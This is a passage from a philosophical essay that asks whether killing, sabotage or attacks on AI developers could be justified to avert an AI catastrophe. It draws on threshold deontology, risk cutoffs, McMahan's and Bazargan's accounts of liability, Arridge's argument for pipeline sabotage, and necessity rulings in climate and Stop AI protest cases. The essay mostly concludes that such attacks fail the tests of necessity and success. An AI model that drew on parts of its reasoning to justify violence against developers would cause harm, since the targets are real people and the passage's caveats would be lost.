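Johnson then argues that respect itself requires a threshold. To respect people, we must take them into account when our choices affect them, and we aren't doing so if no number of them could change our decision. An absolutist in Janik's position may grieve for the 10,001, but stops considering them on learning that the rescue involves killing. The duty not to kill is still much stronger than the duty to rescue, so respect doesn't allow a surgeon to kill one patient for organs that would save five.

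This argument only partly succeeds. An absolutist can reply that the 10,001 still affect what Janik should do, since he might have to risk his life, give up everything he owns and break many lesser rules for their sake. Janik's remorse also does nothing for the bystander, who dies anyway. Johnson relies on our intuitions about cases to locate the threshold, and doubts that any underlying theory could determine it.

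### Must we do the lesser evil?

Philosophers disagree about whether killing one person is required, or only permitted, when it would be the lesser evil. The standard example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most deontologists think the bystander may divert it but need not. Helen Frowe disagreed in 2018, arguing roughly that people must prevent serious harm to others when they can do so without violating anyone's rights or making an unreasonable sacrifice. On her view, if diverting the trolley is justified, it infringes the one person's right without violating it, so the bystander has no good reason to let five people die.

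In *Must we turn the trolley?*, Lillehammer (2023) defends the usual view against Frowe. In *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, Lazar and Graham (2019) also argue that a lesser evil is often merely permissible. This position is attractive partly because a bystander who does nothing respects a right that the person on the side track still has, and it would be surprising if that were wrong.

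This bears on the taunt that people who fear extinction from AI must be insincere if they haven't attacked anyone. If lesser evils are optional, someone could believe that an attack was justified and would save humanity, yet do nothing wrong by refusing to kill. On Frowe's view, the refusal would be wrong if the attack really was the lesser evil and didn't demand too great a sacrifice from the attacker.

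Whether killing to prevent a catastrophe is optional or obligatory also matters to people who are unsure if enough is at stake to justify it. If killing is at most optional, they can refuse without risk of acting wrongly, whether or not the stakes reach the threshold. If it might be obligatory, refusing could also be wrong, and they have to weigh that risk against the risk of killing without justification.

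Lazar and Graham argue that optional lesser evils make it harder for deontologists to build a theory of risk. Under standard decision theory, we rank our options and should choose the best, but an optional act doesn't fit easily into a ranking. Tenenbaum (2017) gives an example in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*: many deontologists think we may skip dinner to save one person, and may go to dinner instead of saving two, but may not save one person instead of two. If being allowed to do either meant that the two options were equally good, saving one person would be as good as dinner, and dinner as good as saving two, so saving one would be as good as saving two.

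### When an act might kill

Drastic measures usually involve uncertainty about whether the act will kill an innocent person and, separately, whether it will prevent the catastrophe. An assassin intends the death but can only guess at its effect on the catastrophe, while a saboteur may be unsure about both.

Jackson and Smith (2006) argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* that absolutists can't deal with uncertainty about whether an act breaks a prohibition. If the prohibition on killing covers every act that might kill an innocent person, it forbids driving a friend to the airport, because we might hit a pedestrian. If it covers only acts that are certain to kill, it forbids almost nothing, because even a gunman at close range might miss. A natural compromise is to forbid acts whose chance of killing is above some cutoff, such as 5%.

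Jackson and Smith's example shows a problem with applying a prohibition only above a cutoff probability. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. The marksman's moral theory requires shooting a skier who is trying to kill people and absolutely forbids shooting one who doesn't know about the danger. Suppose each skier has a 3% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. If the prohibition applies only when the chance of killing an innocent person is above 5%, the marksman may shoot either skier. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.97², or 5.9%, so the marksman may not shoot both. Judging each shot separately doesn't solve the problem, because the marksman might be able to hit both skiers with one bullet, and surely the number of bullets can't determine whether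 killing them is permissible.

Huemer finds the same difficulty in criminal justice. Someone who agrees with Anscombe about punishing the innocent must still allow courts to convict people on less than certain evidence. If each conviction has a 1% chance of being mistaken, a court that convicts 100 people has a 63% chance of punishing at least one innocent person. A national court system is practically certain to punish someone innocent, so Anscombe's principle seems to rule out having such a system.

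In 2008 Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch proposed applying the cutoff separately to each possible victim. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, since neither has more than a 3% chance of being wrongfully killed. But Huemer objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, that this favours spreading risks over many people. With a 5% cutoff, it could be permissible to expose 1,000 people to a 4.9% chance of death each, even though about 49 of them would die, but it would be wrong to expose one person to a 5.1% chance.

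### A cutoff that isn't arbitrary

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive a cutoff from a principle that hardly anyone would reject. One option "stochastically dominates" another if it is at least as likely to meet any standard we set for a good result, and more likely to meet some. It is hard to see how choosing the dominated option could be rational.

Tarsney imagines someone who has tickets for a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. For an absolutist about promises, the best result is to keep a promise and the worst is to break one. If there was no promise, going to the game is better than painting.

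| | If there was a promise | If there was no promise |
|---|---|---|
| Paint the house | Best | Third best |
| Go to the game | Worst | Second best |

If the chance of a promise is 50%, painting dominates. Painting is certain to give at least the third-best result, while the game has an even chance of doing so. The two are equally likely to give at least the second-best result, and only painting can give the best. If the chance of a promise is 49%, painting no longer dominates, because the game has a 51% chance of giving at least the second-best result. An absolutist with a safe alternative should therefore avoid any act that is at least 50% likely to break a constraint. Some Catholic theologians held a similar view, called probabiliorism, which allowed a morally risky act only if it was more likely to be right than wrong.

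A 50% cutoff is far too permissive for serious wrongs, since it would allow a judge to sentence someone with a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney presents the cutoff as a minimum to which deontologists can add stricter rules, but concedes that they move closer to an expected-value theory if their rule accounts for both the probability and the seriousness of a wrong.

As for the skiers, Tarsney argues that the marksman makes two choices even when one bullet carries out both, and that we should judge each choice separately. But if the marksman can only shoot both skiers or neither, there is just one choice, and its 5.9% chance of killing someone innocent exceeds the 5% cutoff. Awkwardly, the same shot would be permissible if the marksman could also shoot each skier alone.

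### Giving the benefits a limit

*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach 2019) defends absolutism using expected utility theory, even though the two seem opposed. It starts from the claim that we should save a life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache. A theory can represent such claims by letting the total value of the lesser good approach a limit as its quantity grows, and giving the more important consideration a value above that limit.

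*Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* applies the idea to killing. Suppose that saving lives has a value of at most 100, however many people we save, and that killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person is then wrong, even if it saves everyone else. A 5% chance of killing one has an expected value of only −50, which saving enough people can outweigh. No number of lives saved can outweigh a chance above 10%.

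This approach also avoids the contradiction about pairs of acts. Suppose two rescues each have a 6% chance of killing an innocent person, which counts 60 against each rescue, and each saves lives worth 70. Because of the limit, the lives that both rescues would save are worth only 85 together. Either rescue is permissible alone, but someone who has carried out one may not carry out the other, because the second would add only 15 in value, which is less than the 60 against it. These verdicts are consistent because each rescue was permitted only if the other was not attempted. But it seems unfair that the people still in danger lose their claim to a rescue because somebody has already saved other people.

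We can include the chance of success in the same calculation. If a measure has a 1% chance of killing an innocent person, that counts as 10 against it. Even if all of humanity is at stake, the measure must then have more than a 10% chance of being what prevents the catastrophe. The size of the catastrophe can't compensate for a tiny chance of preventing it, because the value of saving people has a limit. Theories with such a limit are "timid" in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, and have the drawbacks of timid theories.

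Absolutists can also ignore very small chances of breaking a constraint. Barrington (2022) notes that this lets their theories give enough guidance about risky acts. But it brings back the problems with probability cutoffs, including that the verdict can change when we describe the same danger in more detail.

### Risk as a difference in kind

Tenenbaum rejects the assumption that deontologists should multiply probabilities by values. Multiplication makes sense for someone trying to produce as much of something as possible. A person who refuses to lie because they respect others isn't trying to maximise anything, so it is unclear what multiplying a 50% chance of lying by the wrongness of a lie would measure.

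Tenenbaum describes a driver who could save several days by taking a truck across farmland where children, too short to see from the cab, often play. It would be wrong to drive across just to sell wheat. It would also be wrong when the children are on holiday and more of them are likely to be outside, even if the truck were carrying food to a famine. But during the harvest, when a strictly enforced rule keeps children off the land, the driver should take the food across. The verdicts change with the probability of hitting a child, so they may seem to follow from multiplying the probability of each outcome by how good or bad it would be.

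Tenenbaum explains that the driver would be doing different kinds of thing. Seriously endangering a child is disrespectful in itself, but we don't owe one another a guarantee of complete safety. The boundary between the two is vague, so a tiny difference in risk doesn't matter. For example, if it is wrong to shoot at an attacker because the bullet would probably hit a bystander, reducing that risk very slightly by aiming a millimetre to one side can't make the shot permissible.

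If the shooter keeps moving the gun, the shot must become permissible at some point. Tenenbaum admits that this is difficult to explain, but every account of vague boundaries has the same difficulty. For drastic measures, the more serious gap is that the account classifies acts without settling how much it would take to justify them. A saboteur who seriously endangers a guard has done a recognisable kind of wrong, but the account doesn't tell us whether a chance of preventing extinction could excuse it.

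### Expected lives or near-certainty?

Suppose an act is certain to kill an innocent person, and that saving 1,000 people for certain would justify it. Would a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people also justify it?

If the threshold counts expected lives, the prohibition gives way easily. A 1% chance of saving 8 billion people equals 80 million expected lives, which is 80,000 times the threshold of 1,000. A much smaller chance would be enough, even if the threshold were considerably higher. The table gives the smallest reduction in extinction risk that would justify killing one person.

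| Expected lives needed to justify killing one person | Reduction in the risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 80 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 8 |

With the lower thresholds, the constraint hardly restrains anyone who believes that a killing would reduce the risk at all, while the highest threshold makes it wrong to kill one person even when this would certainly save 900 million. But if future generations count too, even the highest threshold is easy to meet. Measures that are more likely to cause extinction than to prevent it would still be unjustified, but they would be unjustified even without a constraint. A deontologist who counts expected lives in this way therefore gives up most of the protection that constraints were meant to provide.

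The opposite view is that a killing is justified only if it is practically certain to prevent the catastrophe. Almost no case meets this standard. If the risk of extinction is 10%, even an act that removed the whole risk would have only a 10% chance of making a difference, because humanity would have survived anyway in the other 90% of cases.

That seems too strict. If Janik's bomb could destroy a city of 10 million people but had a 50% chance of failing by itself, many threshold deontologists would still want him to disarm it, even though this would kill the bystander. If 20 such bombs threatened 20 cities, requiring near-certainty would save 20 bystanders but allow about ten cities to be destroyed.

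### Between the extremes

One compromise is to require both a large number of lives saved in expectation and a substantial chance of success, perhaps 10%. The second condition is there because we should be able to justify the killing to the victim. A reasonable person might accept "your death will probably save everyone" as a justification, but not "your death will make everyone very slightly safer".

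But requiring a minimum chance of success creates the same problem with combined acts as Jackson and Smith's cutoff. Suppose ten people each consider a killing that has an independent 2% chance of preventing extinction. Each killing alone would fall below the minimum and be forbidden, but a plan for all ten would be allowed because it has an 18% chance of success. In Huemer's harmless version, a donor can support two struggling artists, and the chance of a masterpiece is high enough to justify both gifts together but not either one alone. With killings, the rule would give a would-be attacker a reason to recruit others, much as someone in Alexander's case benefits from dragging another person into danger.

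Capping the value of saving lives gives a smoother compromise. Suppose saving n people has a value of 100 × n / (n + 1,000), and killing an innocent person has a value of −50. A killing is then justified if it is certain to save more than 1,000 people. If it might save 10,000, it needs at least a 55% chance of success. Even with 8 billion lives at stake, it needs more than a 50% chance, and adding future generations makes practically no difference.

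These figures keep the constraint strong, but they have harsh implications. Killing two people has a disvalue of 100, so it would never be permissible, even if it were certain to save humanity. If we lowered the disvalue of each killing to 1, it would be permissible to kill up to 99 people to be certain of saving humanity, but also to kill one person for slightly more than a 1% chance of doing so. As long as the disvalues of separate killings add up, allowing more killings when success is certain means allowing a single killing for a smaller chance of success. The limit also implies that saving 8 billion people is hardly better than saving a million, which many people who worry about extinction would reject.

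Some philosophers prefer to ask whether a risk belongs to a fair practice. *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes Sven Ove Hansson's proposal that we may expose someone to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This explains why we may drive near pedestrians, who also benefit from roads and deliveries. It seems to rule out private attacks, since nobody benefits from living among people who may kill them because of a personal forecast. The proposal could arguably allow a public policy of killing one person to save 8 billion, since the policy would be to everyone's advantage if nobody knew in advance who would die. But such a policy would need reliable ways of identifying these cases, and a lone attacker has no such policy to rely on. Political theorists discuss a related exception for states, called "supreme emergency".

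A threshold deontologist could also set a standard for the evidence. A criminal court may imprison someone without being certain of their guilt, but not because of a juror's hunch, even if the juror describes it as a 95% probability. Likewise, a person who plans to kill an innocent bystander could owe that bystander good evidence that the killing is necessary and would work. Janik might have such evidence, because he can inspect the bomb. Someone who hopes that a killing will change how companies and governments develop a technology has no comparable evidence, and assigning a probability to that hope doesn't provide any. The standard has a drawback: an unprecedented catastrophe may give no good evidence until it is too late to act, so following the standard would sometimes mean allowing a disaster that a lucky guess would have prevented.

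## Is it defence of others to stop the people who create the risk?

Drastic measures against the people who build a dangerous technology might also be justified as defence of others, because those people create the risk. In June 2026, on the day a member of Stop AI went on trial for blocking the entrance to OpenAI, the AI researcher David Krueger told her supporters that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". Krueger was urging non-violent action, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026), but his comparison suggests this argument for drastic measures. We may use force against a gunman to protect his victims without first showing that thousands of lives are at stake.

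### Liability and the lesser evil

Suppose a man is trying to murder someone who can survive only by killing him. Nearly everyone except strict pacifists thinks the victim may do so. The usual explanation is that the attacker is liable, meaning he has lost his right not to be killed, so killing him doesn't wrong him. The reason can't be that killing him saves more lives, since one person dies either way.

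In a lesser-evil case such as the trolley problem, the person on the side track, unlike an attacker, still has a right not to be killed, so the good done has to be much greater than the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), an attacker also has no claim to compensation and may not fight back against his victim's justified defence, whereas some philosophers think the person on the side track may use force to stop the bystander from diverting the trolley.

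If AI developers are liable to be harmed, the thresholds that protect innocent people don't apply to them, so a much smaller benefit could justify harming them. But being liable doesn't mean they deserve harm. If someone deserves to die, we have a reason to kill them even when nobody needs to die, and liability alone doesn't give us that reason.

### Responsibility for a threat

Philosophers agree that the murderer is liable but disagree about people who endanger others without meaning to. Some think people are liable only if they are to blame for the threat. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that anyone who would violate a person's right not to be killed unless stopped is liable, even someone whom the wind has blown down a well towards a person trapped at the bottom.

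McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, takes a position between these. He holds that people are liable if they act without objective justification and are morally responsible for the resulting threat of harm to someone who is not liable to that harm. An "objective" justification depends on the facts, including facts the person couldn't have known.

McMahan's main example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and is about to kill a pedestrian. The driver isn't to blame, but because she chose to drive, knowing that driving always carries a small risk to others, McMahan thinks it fairer that she suffer the harm than the pedestrian. The pedestrian may therefore kill her if nothing else will work. By contrast, a man is not liable to be killed if he is about to make a call on a phone that a villain has secretly wired to a bomb, because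 using a phone isn't the kind of act that endangers people.

AI developers resemble the driver more than the man with the phone. At the press conference before her trial, Stop AI member Wynd Kaufmyn quoted Altman's remark that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us". People who say such things can hardly argue later that the danger was unforeseeable.

A good motive might not protect them either. Some developers say they build powerful AI because somebody less careful would otherwise do it first. McMahan considers an ambulance driver who loses control on the way to an accident and veers towards a pedestrian. We may hesitate to call this driver liable. But it would be wrong to run over a pedestrian knowingly to reach the accident, so the journey is unjustified given what actually happens. McMahan finds no clear point at which a motive becomes good enough to make a difference, since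 people also drive to take a child to the doctor or a sick dog to the vet.

People can be liable for threats that someone else carries out. McMahan thinks an official who invents bad legal arguments for torture may be liable to be harmed if that would prevent the torture. But a murderer's mother isn't liable for having had a child, although she could have foreseen a tiny chance that the child would kill someone. McMahan leaves open exactly which causal connections make a person responsible for what someone else does. The head of an AI company seems fairly similar to the official, and a cleaner in its offices more like the mother. Investors and paying customers are harder to classify.

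The larger difficulty is that McMahan's driver is about to kill someone, and nobody knows whether AI developers are. If AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, there is a 90% chance that they aren't threatening humanity's survival. McMahan discusses a villain who pulls the trigger without knowing that his gun is empty, and suspects that the villain is liable because he is culpably trying to kill. Developers aren't trying to kill anyone, so they are more like someone who fires a revolver at a crowd, knowing that one chamber in ten is loaded. Many of us would call that person liable whether or not the next chamber was loaded, because taking the risk is so reckless. Whether developers are reckless in this way is disputed, since many of them expect AI to save many lives.

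McMahan's account can also make a mistaken defender liable. In another example, a frightened resident attacks a harmless stranger whom she reasonably mistakes for his twin brother, an escaped murderer. The stranger is permitted to kill her to save himself. If AI would have been safe, a person who attacked a developer to prevent extinction would be in the resident's position, however sincere their fear.

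### Knowingly taking a small risk

Some philosophers think it far too harsh that a careful driver should lose the right to life. Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, proposes that liability should depend on how responsible the person is:

limit of liability = harm threatened × degree of responsibility

Suppose the driver is 5% responsible for the threat to the pedestrian's life. She is then liable to no more defensive harm than someone who is fully responsible for threatening a harm 5% as bad as death, such as a broken wrist. We may not kill someone to stop them from breaking another person's wrist, so the driver is not liable to be killed.

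Bazargan thinks the pedestrian may still kill the driver, and justifies this partly by her liability and partly as the lesser evil. Suppose someone fully culpable for a harm is liable to suffer ten times as much as they threaten. The driver is then liable to ten times 5%, or half, of the harm of death. If she would lose 60 years of life by dying, her liability covers 30 of them, and the other 30 need a lesser-evil justification. If a lesser evil must prevent ten times as much harm as it causes, killing her would have to save 300 years of life, but the pedestrian has only 60 to lose.

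Bazargan closes this gap by giving less weight to the harm the driver suffers because she, unlike the pedestrian, has some responsibility for the fact that one of them must die. On these figures, the discount has to be at least 80%, which is a lot to base on 5% responsibility.

Such refinements matter less when thexcatastrophe is larger. Bazargan imagines a careful driver transporting volatile materials when an explosion threatens 20 people. If the driver is 5% responsible for the 20 deaths, that is equivalent to being fully responsible for one, so the driver is liable to be killed. With 8 billion lives in danger, almost any degree of responsibility would be enough. Someone who was one-millionth responsible for human extinction would bear responsibility equivalent to 8,000 deaths.

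The 5% measures responsibility for a threat that already exists, not the probability that there is one. Bazargan also assumes that we can add up harms to different people.

Jonathan Quong denies that the careful driver is liable at all. He argues that careful driving benefits people so much overall that we have no right against others doing it, even though it exposes us to some risk. AI companies could make a similar case, but it would be more convincing if the public had settled through its laws how much risk is acceptable, as it has with driving.

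### The conditions on defensive harm

A person can be liable to some harm without being liable to every harm. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman can avoid a slap over some spilt tomato juice only by killing her attacker with a flamethrower, which would be disproportionate.

Proportionality has two parts. *Narrow* proportionality covers harm to people who are liable, and is fairly permissive. The victim of a murderous gang may kill several of its members to save one life. *Wide* proportionality covers harm to everybody else, which must be justified as the lesser evil. If the victim's only weapon is a grenade that would also kill a passer-by, the victim needs a much stronger reason to throw it. So even if a company's executives were liable, anyone who attacked its offices would need a separate justification for endangering cleaners, visitors and firefighters.

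Necessity requires the defender to avert the threat in the least harmful way, although harm to the attacker counts for less than harm to the victim. The chances of success also matter. Killing an attacker may be necessary if it has a 90% chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has only a 10% chance, but perhaps not if breaking his arm has a 70% chance.

Some philosophers think the comparison should be wider still. Suppose a defender has time to save only one of two victims. Alice's attacker can be stopped only by killing him, but a loud noise would frighten off Vicky's. Killing is therefore necessary to save Alice, but the defender could save a life without killing by helping Vicky instead. If that option counts against killing Alice's attacker, an activist must compare an attack on a company with every lawful way of doing as much good, including ways that don't involve the company.

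Defensive harm must also have a reasonable prospect of success, because a harm can't be necessary for something it won't achieve. This seems to forbid a man surrounded by a gang from shooting one or two of them before he dies, which many people find absurd. Some philosophers answer that he is defending his honour, and others that he is protesting against the wrong. These answers may work for a victim in his last moments, but they don't help someone who kills to make extinction less likely.

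On some views, and traditionally in the law of self-defence, the threat must also be imminent (about to happen). Many philosophers think imminence matters mainly as evidence of necessity, since a distant threat usually leaves time for other solutions. If a kidnapper has promised to kill a woman in a week, and today is her only chance to escape, she seems entitled to use force today. A long delay therefore doesn't rule out defensive force, but it makes it much harder to show that nothing else will work.

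Finally, the people a defender protects may have to accept the defence, or at least not refuse it. Suppose an aggressor is sawing through the cable of a lift with five people inside, and a rescuer can stop him only in a way that also kills an innocent bystander. Killing the bystander would be proportionate to save five people but not four. On one view, if one of the five refuses to be saved in this way, the rescuer can count only four lives and must not act. Likewise, someone who endangers bystanders by attacking the people who create a catastrophic risk could not count the benefit to those who reject violence on their behalf, which probably means most of humanity. But with 8 billion people at risk, even a small minority who accepted it would be a very large number.

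### Arridge's argument for sabotage

The most careful attempt to apply these ideas to a global danger concerns the climate. Arridge (2023), in *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?*, argues that destroying property for environmental ends can be defence of others. The argument has five premises:

1. Runaway climate change will do severe harm to people now alive and to later generations.
2. Some agents, such as oil companies, contribute enormously to it, and do so wrongly and culpably.
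3. Anyone who wrongly and culpably harms others is liable to defensive harm that is effective and proportionate.
4. The victims, and people acting for them, have a justification for inflicting such harm.
5. Destroying these agents' property can be a proportionate and effective way to stop or slow what they are doing.

Arridge concludes that effective and proportionate sabotage is justified "pro tanto", which means that other considerations may still make it wrong. This justification covers only property, which counts as destroyed when it can no longer serve its purpose.

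To show that some companies are culpable, Arridge points out that oil firms funded early climate research, used the results to plan drilling in a melting Arctic, and lobbied against cleaner alternatives. Arridge also cites a 2017 report that linked 100 fossil-fuel producers to 71% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions. Most of those emissions come from customers burning the fuel, but Arridge holds the companies responsible because they could have moved to alternatives and their customers mostly couldn't.

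The first premise raises the problem of choices that affect who is born, since many future victims of warming will exist only because of it. Arridge assumes that this problem has some solution. In 2025, Joseph Bowen and James Goodrich offered another way round it, arguing that a person can be liable for acting impermissibly even if the act wrongs nobody. On the ordinary view of liability, someone defending others against extinction can count the 8 billion people it would kill but not the trillions who would never be born, because nobody can wrong a person who never exists.

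Arridge replaces the necessity condition with a weaker one. Suppose you could stop a very ticklish attacker either with a hard blow or by tickling his cheek with a feather. A strict necessity condition would allow only the feather, even if you had no idea it would work. Arridge therefore requires a defensive harm to be effective, given what the defender knows and the chances of success, rather than to be the least harmful option that would work. Sabotage could meet this condition even if a long peaceful campaign might eventually succeed.

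But the feather example gives us no reason to replace or relax the necessity condition, which can already deal with it. As most philosophers understand the condition, defenders have to compare only the options they have reason to believe are available, and may consider how likely each is to succeed. Someone who knows nothing about the attacker's ticklishness may therefore strike him. Saboteurs, however, know that lawful campaigns exist, so they fail the condition unless they have reason to think such campaigns much less promising than sabotage.

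### Would sabotage work?

Edmund Tweedy Flanigan argued in 2021 that political violence against the state can seldom be justified as self-defence, because it is rarely effective and proportionate. Arridge replies that sabotage *can* be both. It may directly stop a harmful activity, and it may frighten investors away from future projects. These mechanisms are plausible, but showing that sabotage could meet the conditions in theory doesn't answer Flanigan's claim that violence rarely does. Arridge leaves the general effectiveness of sabotage to historians and social scientists.

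Flanigan also defended some political violence as a form of protest that may be fitting and proportionate even when it won't change anything. This argument might excuse some riots, but it would hardly justify a grave harm, because the value of expressing a protest is small compared with a life.

Arridge accepts that sabotage might injure bystanders, turn the public against the movement, or raise oil prices and so hurt the world's poorest people. On prices, Arridge asks whether saboteurs are responsible for effects that depend on what governments and markets do next. But frightening investors also works through other people's decisions, so saboteurs who rely on indirect benefits like this have to count the indirect harms too. If they could disclaim those harms, oil companies could use the same excuse, because their customers decide to burn the fuel.

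The number of people who contribute to a harm also matters. In one example, a villain holds a victim down in a bath while 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water, and 100 litres are enough to drown the victim. No single helper makes a difference, but it seems permissible for the victim to kill one of them if that is the only way to escape. Bazargan holds people who cooperate in a crime responsible for what their partners do, so each of 20 conspirators who push a boulder onto someone can be fully responsible, even if fewer could have moved it. But when people act separately and each adds only marginally to a harm that would happen anyway, Bazargan thinks it may be right to hold them responsible only for their own share. The staff of one company cooperate, though not in order to kill anyone, while rival companies mostly don't cooperate.

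Even if every contributor is liable, harming one of them has to achieve something. Killing a helper at the bath is useful only if it lets the victim get out, which it won't if the remaining 109 carry on. Climate sabotage can meet this condition more easily, because the harm from warming grows with emissions. Closing one pipeline would prevent some harm if it kept some oil in the ground, though other suppliers might make up the difference. Warming is already hurting people too, so Arridge doesn't have to argue that a merely possible harm can make a company liable.

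### Attacks on AI developers

An attack on AI developers would have a harder time meeting these conditions, and would most clearly fail on the prospect of success. If developers are as replaceable as Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, the attack would be like killing one helper while the rest keep pouring. A short delay could in principle count as a defensive benefit, but the attacker would need evidence that the attack would cause one.

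A private attack would also fail the necessity condition if lawful campaigns have a similar or better chance of working. If Yudkowsky is right that only states could enforce a ban, an attack would be less likely to work than a lawful campaign, and more harmful. The harm to bystanders that *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts would count against wide proportionality.

Narrow proportionality seems the easiest condition to satisfy. If a few people really were about to kill everyone, harming them very severely would be proportionate. This may be why the comparison with shooting a gunman is so persuasive. But in the gunman's case, the threat is visible and shooting him usually ends it.

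All of this also applies to measures other than force. Someone who wants to justify blocking a company's doors as defence also has to show that the blockade will do some good, but they need far less justification than they would for force, because a blockade harms people far less. They may also be able to justify it separately as civil disobedience.

### Necessity in law

A person charged with breaking the law to prevent something worse may plead necessity. Unlike self-defence, that defence doesn't depend on the victim having done anything wrong. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin, even though the owner is innocent.

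The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures, sets out the necessity defence in section 3.02. The defendant must have believed that the act was necessary to avoid a harm to themselves or someone else. That harm must be greater than the one the broken law is meant to prevent, and the court makes this comparison for itself. The defence is unavailable if another law already deals with the situation or if the legislature plainly intended to exclude the defence. People who were reckless or negligent in judging the act necessary lose the defence to crimes that require only recklessness or negligence.

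The Code doesn't require the harm to be imminent, and its drafters thought the defence could sometimes cover killing one person to save several. Many states also require that the danger was imminent or that the defendant had no legal alternative.

English law has been much more reluctant to excuse killing. In 1884 the yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic, leaving its crew of four in a small boat with almost no food or water. After nearly three weeks the captain, Tom Dudley, with Edwin Stephens's agreement, killed the 17-year-old cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was ill and probably dying. The survivors ate his body, and a ship rescued them four days later. The court convicted Dudley and Stephens of murder.

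Lord Coleridge, giving the judgment, asked who was to judge this sort of necessity and how anyone could compare the value of lives. The people making the decision stood to gain from it, and they chose the weakest person present. He admitted that the judges might have given in to the same temptation, but he didn't think this made temptation a defence. The Crown then reduced the death sentences to six months in prison. The case suggests that the law can keep a prohibition while punishing people more leniently if they break it in desperate circumstances.

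Dudley and Stephens faced a certain and immediate danger, and had good reason to believe that killing Parker would prolong their lives. Someone who kills because of a forecast about technology has weaker evidence on every point. English courts have allowed at least one exception to the rule that necessity is no defence to murder. In 2000 the Court of Appeal let surgeons separate conjoined twins, although the operation was certain to kill the weaker twin, because both would otherwise have died. The judges, rather than the surgeons, decided beforehand that the operation was necessary.

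### Why necessity usually fails for protest

*United States v. Schoon*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1991, shows why protesters have such difficulty with the necessity defence. The defendants had obstructed a tax office in Arizona to protest against American aid to El Salvador's government. Under federal law they had to show that they had chosen the lesser evil, that the harm was imminent, that they could reasonably expect their act to avert it directly, and that they had no legal alternative.

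The court ruled that *indirect* civil disobedience, which means breaking a law other than the one people object to, can never meet this test. Obstructing a tax office can help stop a war only if politicians respond by changing their policy, so the causal link depends on somebody else's decision. And if politicians can change the policy, the protesters can petition them lawfully. Protesters reply that petitions often fail, but the court considered an alternative available even if it was unlikely to succeed. On this reasoning, necessity can't excuse a protest whose whole purpose is to influence the government.

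State courts don't have to follow *Schoon*, and they have disagreed about whether climate protesters can argue necessity. On 11 October 2016, activists in four states interrupted the flow of oil through pipelines from Canada. Judges in North Dakota and Montana refused to let the activists argue necessity, and juries convicted them. In Washington State the judge also refused, and a jury convicted Ken Ward of burglary. An appeals court overturned his conviction in 2019, ruling that he should have been allowed to put the defence to the jury. Minnesota's courts allowed the defence, but the trial judge acquitted the activists in 2018 before they could present it, because the prosecution hadn't proved that they damaged the pipeline.

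Ward's victory didn't lead to a general right to plead necessity in Washington. In 2021 the state's Supreme Court ruled against George Taylor, a Lutheran pastor who had blocked a railway used by coal and oil trains, because it found that he had reasonable legal alternatives. The clearest American success came in Boston in March 2018, when a judge found 13 pipeline protesters not responsible by reason of necessity. But prosecutors had already reduced the charges to civil infractions, so the protesters no longer faced criminal convictions, and the ruling didn't bind any other court.

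In the best-known English acquittal, a jury in 2008 cleared six Greenpeace activists of criminal damage at the Kingsnorth coal-fired power station. The activists relied on a law that allows people to damage property to protect other property in immediate need of protection, rather than on the general defence of necessity. They argued that carbon emissions threatened property around the world. In April 2021 another jury acquitted Extinction Rebellion activists who had damaged Shell's London headquarters, although the judge had told the jurors that moral justification didn't amount to a lawful excuse. Juries don't give reasons, so these acquittals may reflect sympathy for the protesters rather than a legal principle.

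English judges have since kept most such arguments away from juries. The Canary reports that the judge at a trial over a climate protest at Heathrow ruled out necessity and self-defence because the threat was not proximate enough and the protest was too far removed from it. The defendants could still argue that they honestly believed the airport's owners would have consented to the damage, but they couldn't support this with evidence about how severe climate change is. The Court of Appeal had limited that defence in March 2024 by holding that such evidence did not concern the circumstances of the damage.

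In another trial, of Just Stop Oil supporters accused of planning to disrupt an airport, the judge withdrew the defence of necessity from all the defendants, and self-defence from the one who had raised it, because there was "no immediate threat". As a result, according to The Canary, the jury heard no expert scientific evidence. Courts are also wary of blaming one person for everything a movement does. When a judge sentenced members of the group in May 2025 for a conspiracy in the summer of 2024, he insisted on treating the conspiracy as limited to the people named in the charge. He said it would have been unfair to hold them responsible for a much wider one (Judiciary of England and Wales, *Sentence R v Daniel Knorr and others*, 2025).

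These rulings make it hard for protesters to claim necessity, because a distant danger isn't imminent and a single protest is unlikely to avert an enormous one. The defence was designed for emergencies such as fires and shipwrecks, and fits slow or uncertain catastrophes badly. But courts have good reason not to extend it much further. A defence available to everyone who sincerely predicts disaster would also protect people whose predictions are wrong, and a jury would have to settle complicated policy questions on the evidence in a trespass case.

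### The Stop AI trial

Police have arrested several members of Stop AI since 2024. Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, was the first to stand trial in San Francisco, for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters on 22 February 2025. Her lawyer subpoenaed Altman to testify about the dangers of AI, but a court quashed the subpoena that December.

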